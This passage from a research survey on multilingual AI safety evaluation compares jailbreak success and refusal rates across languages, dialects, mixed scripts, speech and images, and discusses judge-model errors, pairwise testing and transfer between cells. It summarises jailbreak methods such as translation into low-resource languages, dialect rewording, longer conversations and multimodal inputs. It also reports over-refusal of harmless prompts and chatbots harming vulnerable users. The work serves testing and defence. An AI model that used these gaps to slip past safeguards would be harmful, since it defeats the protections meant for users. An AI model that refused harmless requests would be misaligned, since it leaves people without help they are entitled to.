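The 14 models in this experiment had risk scores from 6 to 51. On tasks that didn't refer to a particular country, 12 of the 14 had lower risk scores in Korean than in English, and the average drop was about 10 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, 28 points, although it had been clearly weaker in low-resource languages on MultiJail.

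Lee and colleagues suspected that the prompts were partly responsible. Red-teamers had refined them repeatedly against American models, which may have tailored the tricks to English and an American setting and made them less effective in translation. To check, the researchers reduced each prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences. The models now complied with 9.6% of requests on average, and the drop from English to Korean shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed models were still safer in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five open models from outside Korea were now less safe in Korean, by 6.0 points.

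These open models would have looked generally safer in Korean to an evaluator who used only the elaborate prompts, and generally less safe to one who used only the plain requests.

Some of the apparent safety in Korean comes from a general tendency to refuse. Some models refused harmless prompts up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* describes a small model that refused harmful prompts about equally often in 12 languages, but refused 6.4% of harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. But refusals can't explain the whole effect in Korean. When Lee and colleagues counted only the answers that weren't refusals, 12 of the 14 models still produced significantly less harmful content in Korean.

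### What a bypass rate measures

A much wider survey from October 2026 seems to contradict the finding that the gap has nearly closed. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, Migone measured the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts answered safely in English that got an unsafe answer in translation. This rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model. Migone works for Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in such findings.

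A bypass rate can be high even when a model is equally safe in two languages, because it leaves out the prompts that get unsafe answers in English and safe ones in the other language. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 300 of 1,000 prompts in English and to 300 in Swahili, and whether a prompt gets a safe answer in one language is unrelated to whether it gets one in the other. Of the 700 prompts with safe English answers, 210 get unsafe answers in Swahili, so the bypass rate is 30%. But 210 of the 300 prompts with unsafe English answers get safe ones in Swahili, which keeps the total number of unsafe answers the same.

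The change in the overall unsafe rate is a better measure of the gap. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of the company's research on ten models and 79 languages, sorts the models into four groups by this measure. The unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 points in one group, about 15 in the second, 6 to 9 in the third, and less than 6 in the fourth, which was unsafe in every language. These gaps are smaller than the bypass rates suggest, but most are far larger than those Lee and colleagues found for leading models.

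The increases were concentrated in certain language families. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Africa's Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families (the latter includes Yoruba and Swahili) than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 20% of answers were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, 29% to 32% would be unsafe in the African ones. Word order made no difference. Welo Data suggests that the amount of training text explains the pattern better than grammar does, but word order was the only grammatical feature it tested.

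Migone's paper is more cautious about the families because those with high bypass rates also tended to have garbled translations. The translations may therefore partly explain why the families ranked similarly across models. The differences in ranking between models remained after every control.

The bypass rates are also a poor guide to which model is safest. Migone calculated them using three ways of conditioning on safe English answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the responses were the same. An evaluator might use all the prompts that a given model answered safely in English, or only those that all ten models answered safely. Using each model's own list could make a weak model look safer than it is, because such a model may refuse only the most blatant requests in English, and those are probably also the easiest to refuse in translation.

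### A joint test by governments

A test by government institutes found gaps between these extremes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators graded the responses.

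The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, though the organisers didn't reveal which was which. The models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts, even though Japanese and Korean are not low-resource languages. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

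Answers that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as likely as the reverse. A bypass rate would have counted only the first kind and suggested a gap between the languages where there was none.

The organisers call their results indicative. They mostly relied on a single run per language, and both models were well behind the most capable models by the time the report appeared.

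### Models that do not understand the question

A model can also pass a safety test in a language because it can't understand it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six older or smaller models with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each response was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

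Most of the models had higher attack success rates in the Nigerian languages, and GPT-4o Mini had the largest increase, 23 points in Yoruba. But poor comprehension kept the Yoruba rates down. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. If a model understands 28% of prompts and gives harmful answers to half of those, its failure rate is 14%. If a later version understood every prompt and still gave harmful answers to half of them, its failure rate would be 50%. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous just by improving its Yoruba.

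*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in newer models, using seven African languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba). A judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' responses, sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither help nor refuse, usually because the tested model has misunderstood the request.

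Each pair of figures in the table gives the rate in English, then the average for the African languages. The last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out deflections.

| Model | Harmful answers | Deflections | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9%, 38.1% | 3.8%, 44.1% | 41%, 68% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5%, 23.5% | 4.5%, 15.8% | 17%, 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8%, 9.3% | 3.5%, 7.6% | 6%, 10% |
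| Grok-4.3 | 17.9%, 11.6% | 3.4%, 10.3% | 19%, 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1%, 2.4% | 21.9%, 44.0% | 3%, 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9%, 32.6% | 5.0%, 24% | 15%, 43% |

GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers slightly less often in the African languages than in English, but it deflected 44.1% of the African-language prompts, and when it engaged, about two-thirds of its answers were harmful. GPT-5.2 has a much smaller gap and understands far more. Grok-4.3 does seem safer in the African languages, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in them as in English.

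The last column is also easy to misread. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it surely understood, so some deflections must be soft refusals. The prompts are also harder than typical ones, because the researchers discarded many that GPT-5.2 easily refused.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that translating a single request into one of four African languages was an ineffective way to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but longer conversations were more successful.

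All these benchmarks leave out the smallest languages. Every language in *TukaBench* has more than 10 million speakers. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in ten African languages, chose them partly by where qualified annotators could be found. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) is one of the few studies to include smaller languages. It tested a single model in four West African languages. The model's refusals held up best in Yoruba, which has the most digital text of the four, and worst in Igala, which has almost none. The dataset was small and a program detected the refusals, so this is only weak evidence that the gap widens in smaller languages.

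### Translation and local detail

Poor translation can make a model appear safer or less safe than it is. If a translator turns the name of a poison into a meaningless word, the model can't give a harmful answer. If the translator picks a rare or vague word that the safeguards don't recognise, the model may help. In the joint government test, machine translations into Cantonese needed heavy editing because they repeatedly switched to Mandarin. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it often dropped the marks that distinguish one word from another. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages, and severe mistranslations produced some of its most extreme results.

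Translation errors don't explain every gap, though. In Gaikwad's small experiment, Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts but to 35 of the 375 translated prompts (9.3%), with five to eight in each of the five languages. Counting only the prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the rate in any language by at most 2.4 percentage points.

Some researchers also adapt prompts to local culture, for example by replacing an American agency with a Korean one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English prompts with translated and adapted versions in up to 60 languages. Translation alone raised the attack success rate of Olmo, an open model, from 0% to 13.7% on one set of prompts, but a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. Adapting the prompts then lowered the rate for most of the leading models, but raised it for Apertus-8B and one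 version of Olmo. Lee and colleagues found that changing the setting from American to Korean, while keeping the prompt in English, lowered the risk score of all 14 models. In *TukaBench*, by contrast, models refused adapted prompts least often.

These researchers adapted prompts in different ways. Lee and colleagues changed the names and institutions but kept the request the same, which isolates the effect of the setting. Many of the adapted prompts in *TukaBench* contain more specific detail than the originals, and others describe situations that the original benchmark didn't cover, such as forging the results of a West African school exam. The *TukaBench* prompts are closer to what local users might type, but a difference in results could come from either the language or the changed request.

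Sometimes a change of country makes a request harmless. One prompt in the joint test was about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian team pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped with this request would not break Canadian law, but a grader using the original English checklist would record a failure.

### When judge models are wrong

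Human graders are scarce, so most of these studies depend on judge models. The joint test compared its judge with human annotators in each language.

| Language | Responses on which the judge agreed with humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 81.1% |
| Telugu | 85.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 89.4% |
| Farsi | 91.1% |
| French | 91.7% |
| Korean | 93.3% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 95% or more |

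The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, which is more than the gap in safety between English and any other language. Vij and colleagues therefore based their safety results on the annotators' grades.

The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain this ranking, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Differences in the prompts may explain some of it. The Cantonese set had no jailbreak prompts, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

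The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model described what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged a breach of privacy.

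Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of human graders reached 0.87. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 against the humans on the original English prompts and 0.65 on their Korean translations, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 and 0.66. Of 14 judge models, 13 did worse on the translations. The exception, Kanana 2, comes from a Korean company, but Solar Open, also Korean, scored only 0.50 on prompts with both Korean language and a Korean setting.

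In *TukaBench*, three native speakers of each of six African languages labelled a sample of 1,500 responses. The judge agreed with them less often in lower-resource languages and in scripts that language models support less well. Welo Data reports high agreement between its automated grader and human experts but gives no figures for individual languages.

Judge errors can create a gap or hide one. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *m* the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured failure rate is

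*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% in both English and Yoruba. The judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of safe English responses and 5% of safe Yoruba ones. The measured rates are then 3.0% and 6.9%, so the model appears to fail more than twice as often in Yoruba. If the true rates are instead 5% in English and 10% in Yoruba, and the judge's only error is missing half of the harmful Yoruba responses, the measured rate is 5% in both languages.

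False alarms matter more as models improve, because there are more safe responses to misjudge and fewer real failures. An evaluator can correct for both errors by having native speakers grade a sample in each language, estimating *m* and *f* from it, and solving the equation for *p*. In the first Yoruba example, this gives (0.069 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.02, the true rate. The sample has to be large, though. If *f* were 4% and the evaluator estimated it at 5%, the corrected rate would be off by about a percentage point, which is half the rate being measured.

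### Leading models and the rest

For the strongest commercial models, the evidence supports a small average safety gap between English and widely spoken low-resource languages. GPT-5.2 showed no gap on MultiJail, but on *TukaBench* its failure rate rose from 5.8% in English to 9.3% in African languages, which is only 3.5 percentage points but a 60% increase. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no gap, and Grok-4.3 was safer in the African languages than in English. Developers have since released more capable models, whose gaps could be larger or smaller.

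A good result for a company's best model doesn't carry over to its cheaper ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had no meaningful gap on MultiJail, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of the six models in the *TukaBench* table. The two tests used different prompts and languages, which may explain part of the contrast, but a developer who offers both models should test both.

Large safety gaps between English and other languages are common among small and open models. Llama 3.1-8B was less safe outside English on MultiJail, in Gaikwad's test, and in a third experiment, where it refused 97.5% of a set of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Turkish has more digital text than Bengali, so the amount of digital text in a language is only a rough guide to where a model will be least safe.

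For most of the world's languages, nobody has good evidence about any model's safety. Migone's survey covers the most languages, but it relied on machine translation and an automated grader, which are both least reliable in the smallest languages.

How much the gap changes a testing plan depends on the plan's aim. Suppose GPT-5.2's rates on *TukaBench* applied to two cells with equal use, one in English and one in an African language. Neyman allocation would give the African-language cell only about 24% more tests than the English cell, because their standard deviations are similar. If each test removes 0.5% of a cell's remaining failures, as assumed earlier, minimax allocation would give the African-language cell the first 94 tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5's rates, it would get the first 170.

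## Dialects, mixed languages, speech, images and specialist subjects

A single language contains many cells. Someone in Cairo may type to a chatbot in the formal Arabic of newspapers or in everyday Egyptian Arabic, using Arabic or Latin letters, or may speak instead. The language comparisons described so far mostly used typed prompts in a standard form of each language, so a model that does well on them can still fail on other forms.

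### Two kinds of error in dialects

When people use a dialect, a safeguard can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones, so evaluators need to measure both errors.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) looked mainly at wrongful blocking. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction was in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. In other versions, the user wrote in standard English but stated an identity, such as a Black man working as a sales executive.

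One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, refused far less often in dialect than when users stated an identity, an effect the paper calls a "dialect jailbreak". But compared with standard English with no stated identity, only Singlish reduced evasions, and stating an identity had a much larger effect than either dialect. In about 2,200 responses per version, Gemma evaded the task 95 times in standard English with no stated identity, 116 times in African American English, 16 times in Singlish and 630 times when the user claimed to be Black.

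Most of the evasions were replies such as requests for the full prompt, which may reflect confusion more than caution. The topics were sensitive but not malicious, so the study doesn't show that dialect gets harmful requests past a safeguard. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the sentence opening was in standard English. The researchers also used just one instruction per dialect, which they drafted with help from a language model. Gemma may have reacted to the wording of that instruction rather than to the dialect, and thousands of responses to the same wording can't rule this out.

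The dialect versions also drew slightly more negative completions, but negative content isn't always harmful. When the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, the models referred vaguely to a former US congressman's "legal trouble". When the prompt was in dialect, they said he had been convicted of corruption and had gone to prison, which is more informative.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) found both errors in the safeguards around image generators. In this August audit, a language model rewrote 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. The researchers ran them through filters that check prompts before image generation. They also tested OpenAI's moderation tool in Egyptian Arabic and Bavarian. The table gives some results for that tool and for NSFW-T, an open-source filter.

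| Filter and error | Standard form | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T blocks harmless prompts | English, 15.6% | Chicano English, 43.8% |
| | English, 15.6% | African American English, 32.4% |
| | English, 15.6% | Jamaican English, 8.0% |
| OpenAI's tool misses harmful prompts | English, 70.0% | African American English, 73.1% |
| | English, 70.0% | Jamaican English, 74.6% |
| | German, 68.1% | Bavarian, 75.9% |
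| | Modern Standard Arabic, 72.3% | Egyptian Arabic, 74.8% |

NSFW-T blocked harmless prompts nearly three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, but only about half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's tool hardly ever blocked a harmless prompt in any of these varieties. It missed most harmful prompts in the standard languages and even more of them in dialect.

To test whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, the researchers added random typos to the standard English prompts until a numerical measure of meaning had shifted as far as it did for the dialect versions. The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T blocked harmless prompts, so its problem seems to be with dialect. For OpenAI's tool, typos accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 extra percentage points of missed prompts in Jamaican English.

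Pictures from the image generator itself, an early version of Stable Diffusion, scored about the same for harmfulness whether or not the prompt was in dialect. A developer with a similar system could therefore look for dialect problems by testing only the text filter, which takes much less work than generating and grading pictures.

The repair may also require little dialect data. Kim, Choi and Kim retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T entirely on standard English, and its accuracy fell to 68% on the group of prompts it handled worst. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, its accuracy on its worst group was above 99%. However, machine translation produced both the training and the test prompts, so a filter might need more examples to handle prompts written by native speakers.

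### Mixed languages and other scripts

Bilingual people often switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested whether changes like these weaken safeguards. They altered 385 harmful requests in four ways in each of 18 languages: ordinary translation, mixing the language with English, writing it in a different script, and translating back and forth by machine, which makes the wording drift.

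Three small open models were generally less safe on prompts translated into languages with less digital text. The effect of changing the script depended more on the script a language normally uses than on how much digital text it has. With the script changed, the models became much less safe in some well-resourced languages, but in a few others they refused more often than in plain English. Mixing languages weakened the safeguards at every resource level. An evaluator who tests only clean translations could therefore rank the languages' safety in the wrong order for people who mix languages or use a different script.

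The failure rates are probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's deflections on *TukaBench* could have raised its failure rate in African languages from 38% to 82%.

A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in languages where the models frequently failed to refuse. The models therefore often had the information they needed to refuse, and developers may need to improve the link between recognising harm and refusing more than the models' grasp of those languages. The classifier did much worse in some of the lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba.

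### The same request in speech and pictures

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave speech models the same requests as text and as audio, in English and Chinese. Openly harmful requests were no more likely to succeed in speech than in text. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clear speech.

The results were different for requests that contained a secret, such as an account number or a software access key, and asked the model to repeat, reformat or save it. The researchers considered it unsafe to comply. Gemini 3 Pro gave the secret back in 23.9% of cases in text, 77.7% in clear speech, and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background noise. All of the open models that Wang and colleagues tested did slightly better in speech than in text, so the gap isn't a general property of speech. Some of these requests may be harmless, since people sometimes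 want their own account number read back to them. But a developer who had tested Gemini 3 Pro only in text would not have known that it gave secrets back far more often in speech.

Typed tests miss risks that come only from the sound of a request, because the words themselves are harmless. One test used a child's voice to ask how to do something that would be fine for an adult, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time, and Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in only 39.5% of cases. When the researchers gave three text models the same words with a note that the speaker was a child, the safest model responded suitably 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, but they often failed to act on them.

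*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a related gap for assistants in wearable devices, which receive a question along with video of what the user sees. Most models understood the safety risks better when the question was typed than when it was spoken in a synthetic voice. The gap was smaller for closed models, and one small open model did better with speech.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison for pictures. It presents 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, using text, pictures, audio, video and combinations. The key phrase might appear as a generated picture, as words inside a picture or as synthetic speech. The researchers calculated failure rates only from inputs the model understood.

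MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 15.6% of requests in plain text. The rate rose to 49.8% when the text came with speech and 62.3% when it came with words inside a picture. Combining all three did not raise the rate further (61.3%).

Other models reacted differently to combinations of media.

| Model | One medium | Two media | Three media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
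| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |

VITA-1.5 had a lower failure rate than the other three models with one medium at a time, but the highest with two. Gemini 3 Pro was about as safe as its predecessor with one medium but had more than twice the failure rate with three, so an evaluator who tested each medium separately would have missed the decline between versions. Pan and colleagues also found that the weakest of the 24 forms differed from model to model, so a developer can't rely on testing only the form that was worst for another company's model.

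### Mental health

The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its language or medium. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on 810 conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers ran every combination three times with each chatbot, and a judge model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

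Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims. Levels of concerning behaviour were significantly lower in these conversations, so testing only typical users would have made the chatbots look safer than they were for vulnerable people.

The scores also depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability and aim. Users with OCD generally received safer replies, but not when they sought to depend on the chatbot or get help with risky actions. An evaluator who tested OCD only with users seeking reassurance might conclude that the chatbots handled it well.

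Grading is harder in a specialist subject. The researchers asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of the exchanges. A doctor's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge model's and 0.41 with another doctor's. The judge was about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors often disagreed. Scores, where lower is better, also depended on which models played the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, when it also played the users and another Anthropic model was the judge. With an OpenAI model in both roles, it scored 1.9, still better than the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original test.

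The University of Oxford, one of the institutions behind the study, cautions that the results don't show how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use. The simulated users were told to draw out unsafe behaviour, which most real users don't try to do. Newer versions of the chatbots generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Evaluators can use the results to decide which users and aims to test, but not to estimate the failure rate when calculating expected harm.

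Thirty profiles also leave out a lot. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that language and culture affect how people express symptoms, so a separate test may be necessary for someone with mania who writes in Hausa.

### When features interact

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the five-cell example, the model fails on 1% of English text inputs and 10% of spoken Egyptian Arabic inputs. Suppose it fails on 2% of inputs in both Egyptian Arabic text and spoken English. Changing only the language or only the medium then adds one percentage point to the failure rate, but changing both adds nine points rather than two. One possible reason is that the model was trained mostly on recordings of formal Arabic, so it often misinterprets the spoken dialect.

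Wang and colleagues report an interaction between language and medium. They gave models scenarios about crime in which two people differed only in a demographic label, and checked whether the model avoided favouring either person without a reason. Kimi-Audio, an open model, stayed neutral in 25.9% of the English cases in text and 73.9% in speech. In Chinese, it stayed neutral in 3.3% of cases in text and 0.6% in speech. Someone who tested only English would conclude that speech makes this model much fairer. Adding a test in Chinese text would not correct that conclusion, because the problem with Chinese speech appears only when Chinese and speech are tested together.

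In the mental health study, harm depended on the combination of vulnerability, aim and chatbot. The Grok models behaved much like the others with users who had OCD, but were far worse with users who had mania. Interactions like these make it risky to predict a cell's failure rate by adding up the effects of its features.

### Pairwise testing

Software engineers have a similar problem when they test programs with many settings. One solution is pairwise testing, in which testers choose a small set of combinations that includes every pair of values from different settings. This works well when most faults depend on only one or two settings.

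For example, three languages, three media and three subjects make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The nine tests in this table cover every pair. Each test combines the language on the left, the medium at the top and the subject in the cell where they meet.

| | Text | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Medicine | Law | Tax |
| Hindi | Law | Tax | Medicine |
| Swahili | Tax | Medicine | Law |

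Hindi appears once with each medium and once with each subject, and speech appears once with each subject. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because the languages and media alone form nine pairs and each test includes only one of those pairs.

On the grid of 6,000 cells, pairwise testing takes at least 2,000 cells, because 100 languages and 20 subjects form 2,000 pairs. At 300 tests per cell, that is 600,000 tests, a third of the full grid's total. The saving grows as evaluators add features. If each language came in four forms (standard, dialect, mixed with English and written in another script), the full grid would have 24,000 cells and take 7.2 million tests, but a well-chosen set of 2,000 cells could still cover every pair.

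Pairwise testing can miss a failure that depends on three features at once. The plan in the table includes spoken Swahili questions about medicine but not law, so a model that fails only on the legal ones can pass all nine tests. If a fault affects just one of the 27 combinations, chosen at random, the plan has a two-thirds chance of missing it. Evaluators could cover every set of three values instead, but that would take all 27 combinations here and at least 8,000 cells on the larger grid.

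Language models also need more than one test per combination. Ordinary software usually does the same thing every time when given the same input, so one run can expose a fault. If a model fails in a cell 10% of the time, a single conversation has a 90% chance of passing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 independent conversations per cell, or 261 for the table's nine cells. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would again take about 300 per cell.

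A failure in one of the nine cells doesn't reveal its cause. If the model gives dangerous answers to spoken Swahili questions about medicine, the cause could be the language, the medium, the subject or some combination of them. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one feature at a time, for instance by typing the same questions in Swahili and then asking them aloud in English.

Pairwise plans also give every pair equal weight. An attacker can search the 18 combinations that the plan leaves out for a weak one, and in a high-severity subject one could be enough to cause a disaster. For those subjects, evaluators have good reason to test every combination of language and medium that could give an attacker useful help, and to reserve pairwise testing for subjects where a missed failure would do less damage. Even a test of every combination covers only the features on the evaluator's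 list. If the list omits the speaker's age, the plan will not include a child asking how to use a power drill.

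## How far a test in one cell predicts another

Transfer is the extent to which safety learned or measured in one cell holds in another. If failures in different cells rise and fall together, an evaluator can test a few cells and estimate the rest. Otherwise, even many tests in other cells won't show how safe an untested cell is.

Every way of weighting tests depends on how well results in one cell predict results in another. A developer who tests in proportion to use runs few tests in small languages and has to infer their failure rates from results in larger languages. A developer worried about attackers has to find the weakest cell, and can skip thousands of candidates only if results in the tested cells predict results in the untested ones. If those predictions are reliable, the developer could test a sample of the 900 high-severity cells in the earlier example instead of all of them.

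A short calculation shows how many tests a prediction is worth. Suppose an evaluator predicts a cell's failure rate *p* from other cells, and such predictions typically miss by *s*. Testing the cell directly *n* times gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so the two methods are equally precise when

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*s*².

If a cell's failure rate is 10%, a prediction that typically misses by 1 percentage point is as accurate as running 900 tests in the cell itself. A prediction that misses by 3 points is as accurate as 100 tests, and one that misses by 10 points is as accurate as 9. Extra tests in the other cells can't remove the part of the error that comes from real differences between cells.

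### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

Some of the best evidence on transfer comes from a Stanford University study of May 2026, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* The researchers used the 315 prompts of MultiJail in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and on a sample of 300 its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched two human evaluators' verdicts 93.2% and 96.6% of the time.

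The researchers analysed the results with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the pupil, the harmful prompt is the question, and a safe response is the correct answer. For prompt *i*, model *j* and language *l*, the equation is

*P*(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)]).

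The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers become probabilities near 100%, and large negative numbers become probabilities near 0%. A safe response is therefore more likely than not when the model's ability, in the first pair of round brackets, exceeds the prompt's difficulty, in the second.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe the model is, with English as the baseline |
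| δⱼₗ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| βᵢ | How hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English |
| γₗ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
| τᵢₗ | How much harder the language makes this particular prompt |
| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For example, a model with θ = 2 responds safely to an English prompt with β = 1 and α = 2 with probability σ(2), or 88%, because the other terms are zero in English. If δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3 in Swahili, the probability drops to σ(1), or 73%. If the Swahili version of this prompt is also unusually hard, with τ = 1, the probability drops to 27%.

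Tests in English help to estimate θ, β and α, which are the same in every language. A modest number of Swahili tests can then estimate γ, because it applies to every prompt and model. But δ and τ are specific to particular combinations, and the larger they are, the less an evaluator can learn about a cell from tests in other cells.

### What carried over

A model that refused more requests about one subject, such as theft, usually refused more about others, such as weapons. The researchers looked for common factors behind the responses and found that one explained most of the shared pattern and was 7.37 times as strong as the next. Failure rates still differed between subjects. On average, the configurations responded safely to 86.5% of prompts about child abuse and 97.8% of requests for personal information. On a second dataset, XSafety, the main factor was only 3.31 times as strong as the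 next, which the researchers consider borderline.

Results in English were a poor guide to which language would be safest. The 22 configurations that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages were all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference wasn't due to incomprehension, since only 2.2% of the Grok responses checked showed that the model had failed to understand the language. The 22 configurations aren't independent, because one model behaves much the same at all its settings, but the proportion is similar when each model is counted once (6 of 16).

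In the XSafety test, the number of configurations that were least safe in English was again 22, this time out of 53. However, eight of the Grok configurations were no longer among them, and eight from OpenAI now were. Even for a single model, the weakest language can depend on the set of prompts.

The researchers hid all the responses in one language, fitted the equation to the other nine and predicted the hidden responses, repeating this for each language. They measured the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe response had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. Predictions that used only each model's average safety scored 0.701, so knowing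 which prompts were hard in other languages helped considerably.

But AUC measures only how well the predictions rank the prompts. If a new language made every prompt harder by the same amount, the ranking would hardly change, while the failure rate might double. An evaluator can't estimate γ for a language without test results in it. They could still use the equation to choose which prompts to try first in that language, but would have to run tests there to find the failure rate.

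The prompts that were unexpectedly hard in one language were also difficult to predict. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. A few cases came from bad translations, such as a Bengali prompt that asked how to heat a car instead of how to hot-wire it, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation.

Predicting how a new company's models would respond was harder. When the researchers hid all of one company's models, the equation scored 0.834. A simpler method, looking up how often the other companies' models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language, scored 0.863. Developers who shared results for each prompt and language could therefore help one another decide what to test.

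The study's models and prompts limit how widely its findings apply. All 16 models were closed, and most were small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Other researchers have found the largest gaps between languages in open models. MultiJail's prompts are public and cover only widely spoken languages. Nobody has shown that the equation would predict results for smaller languages, spoken requests, long conversations or prompts that local speakers wrote themselves.

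### Do models recognise harm in every language?

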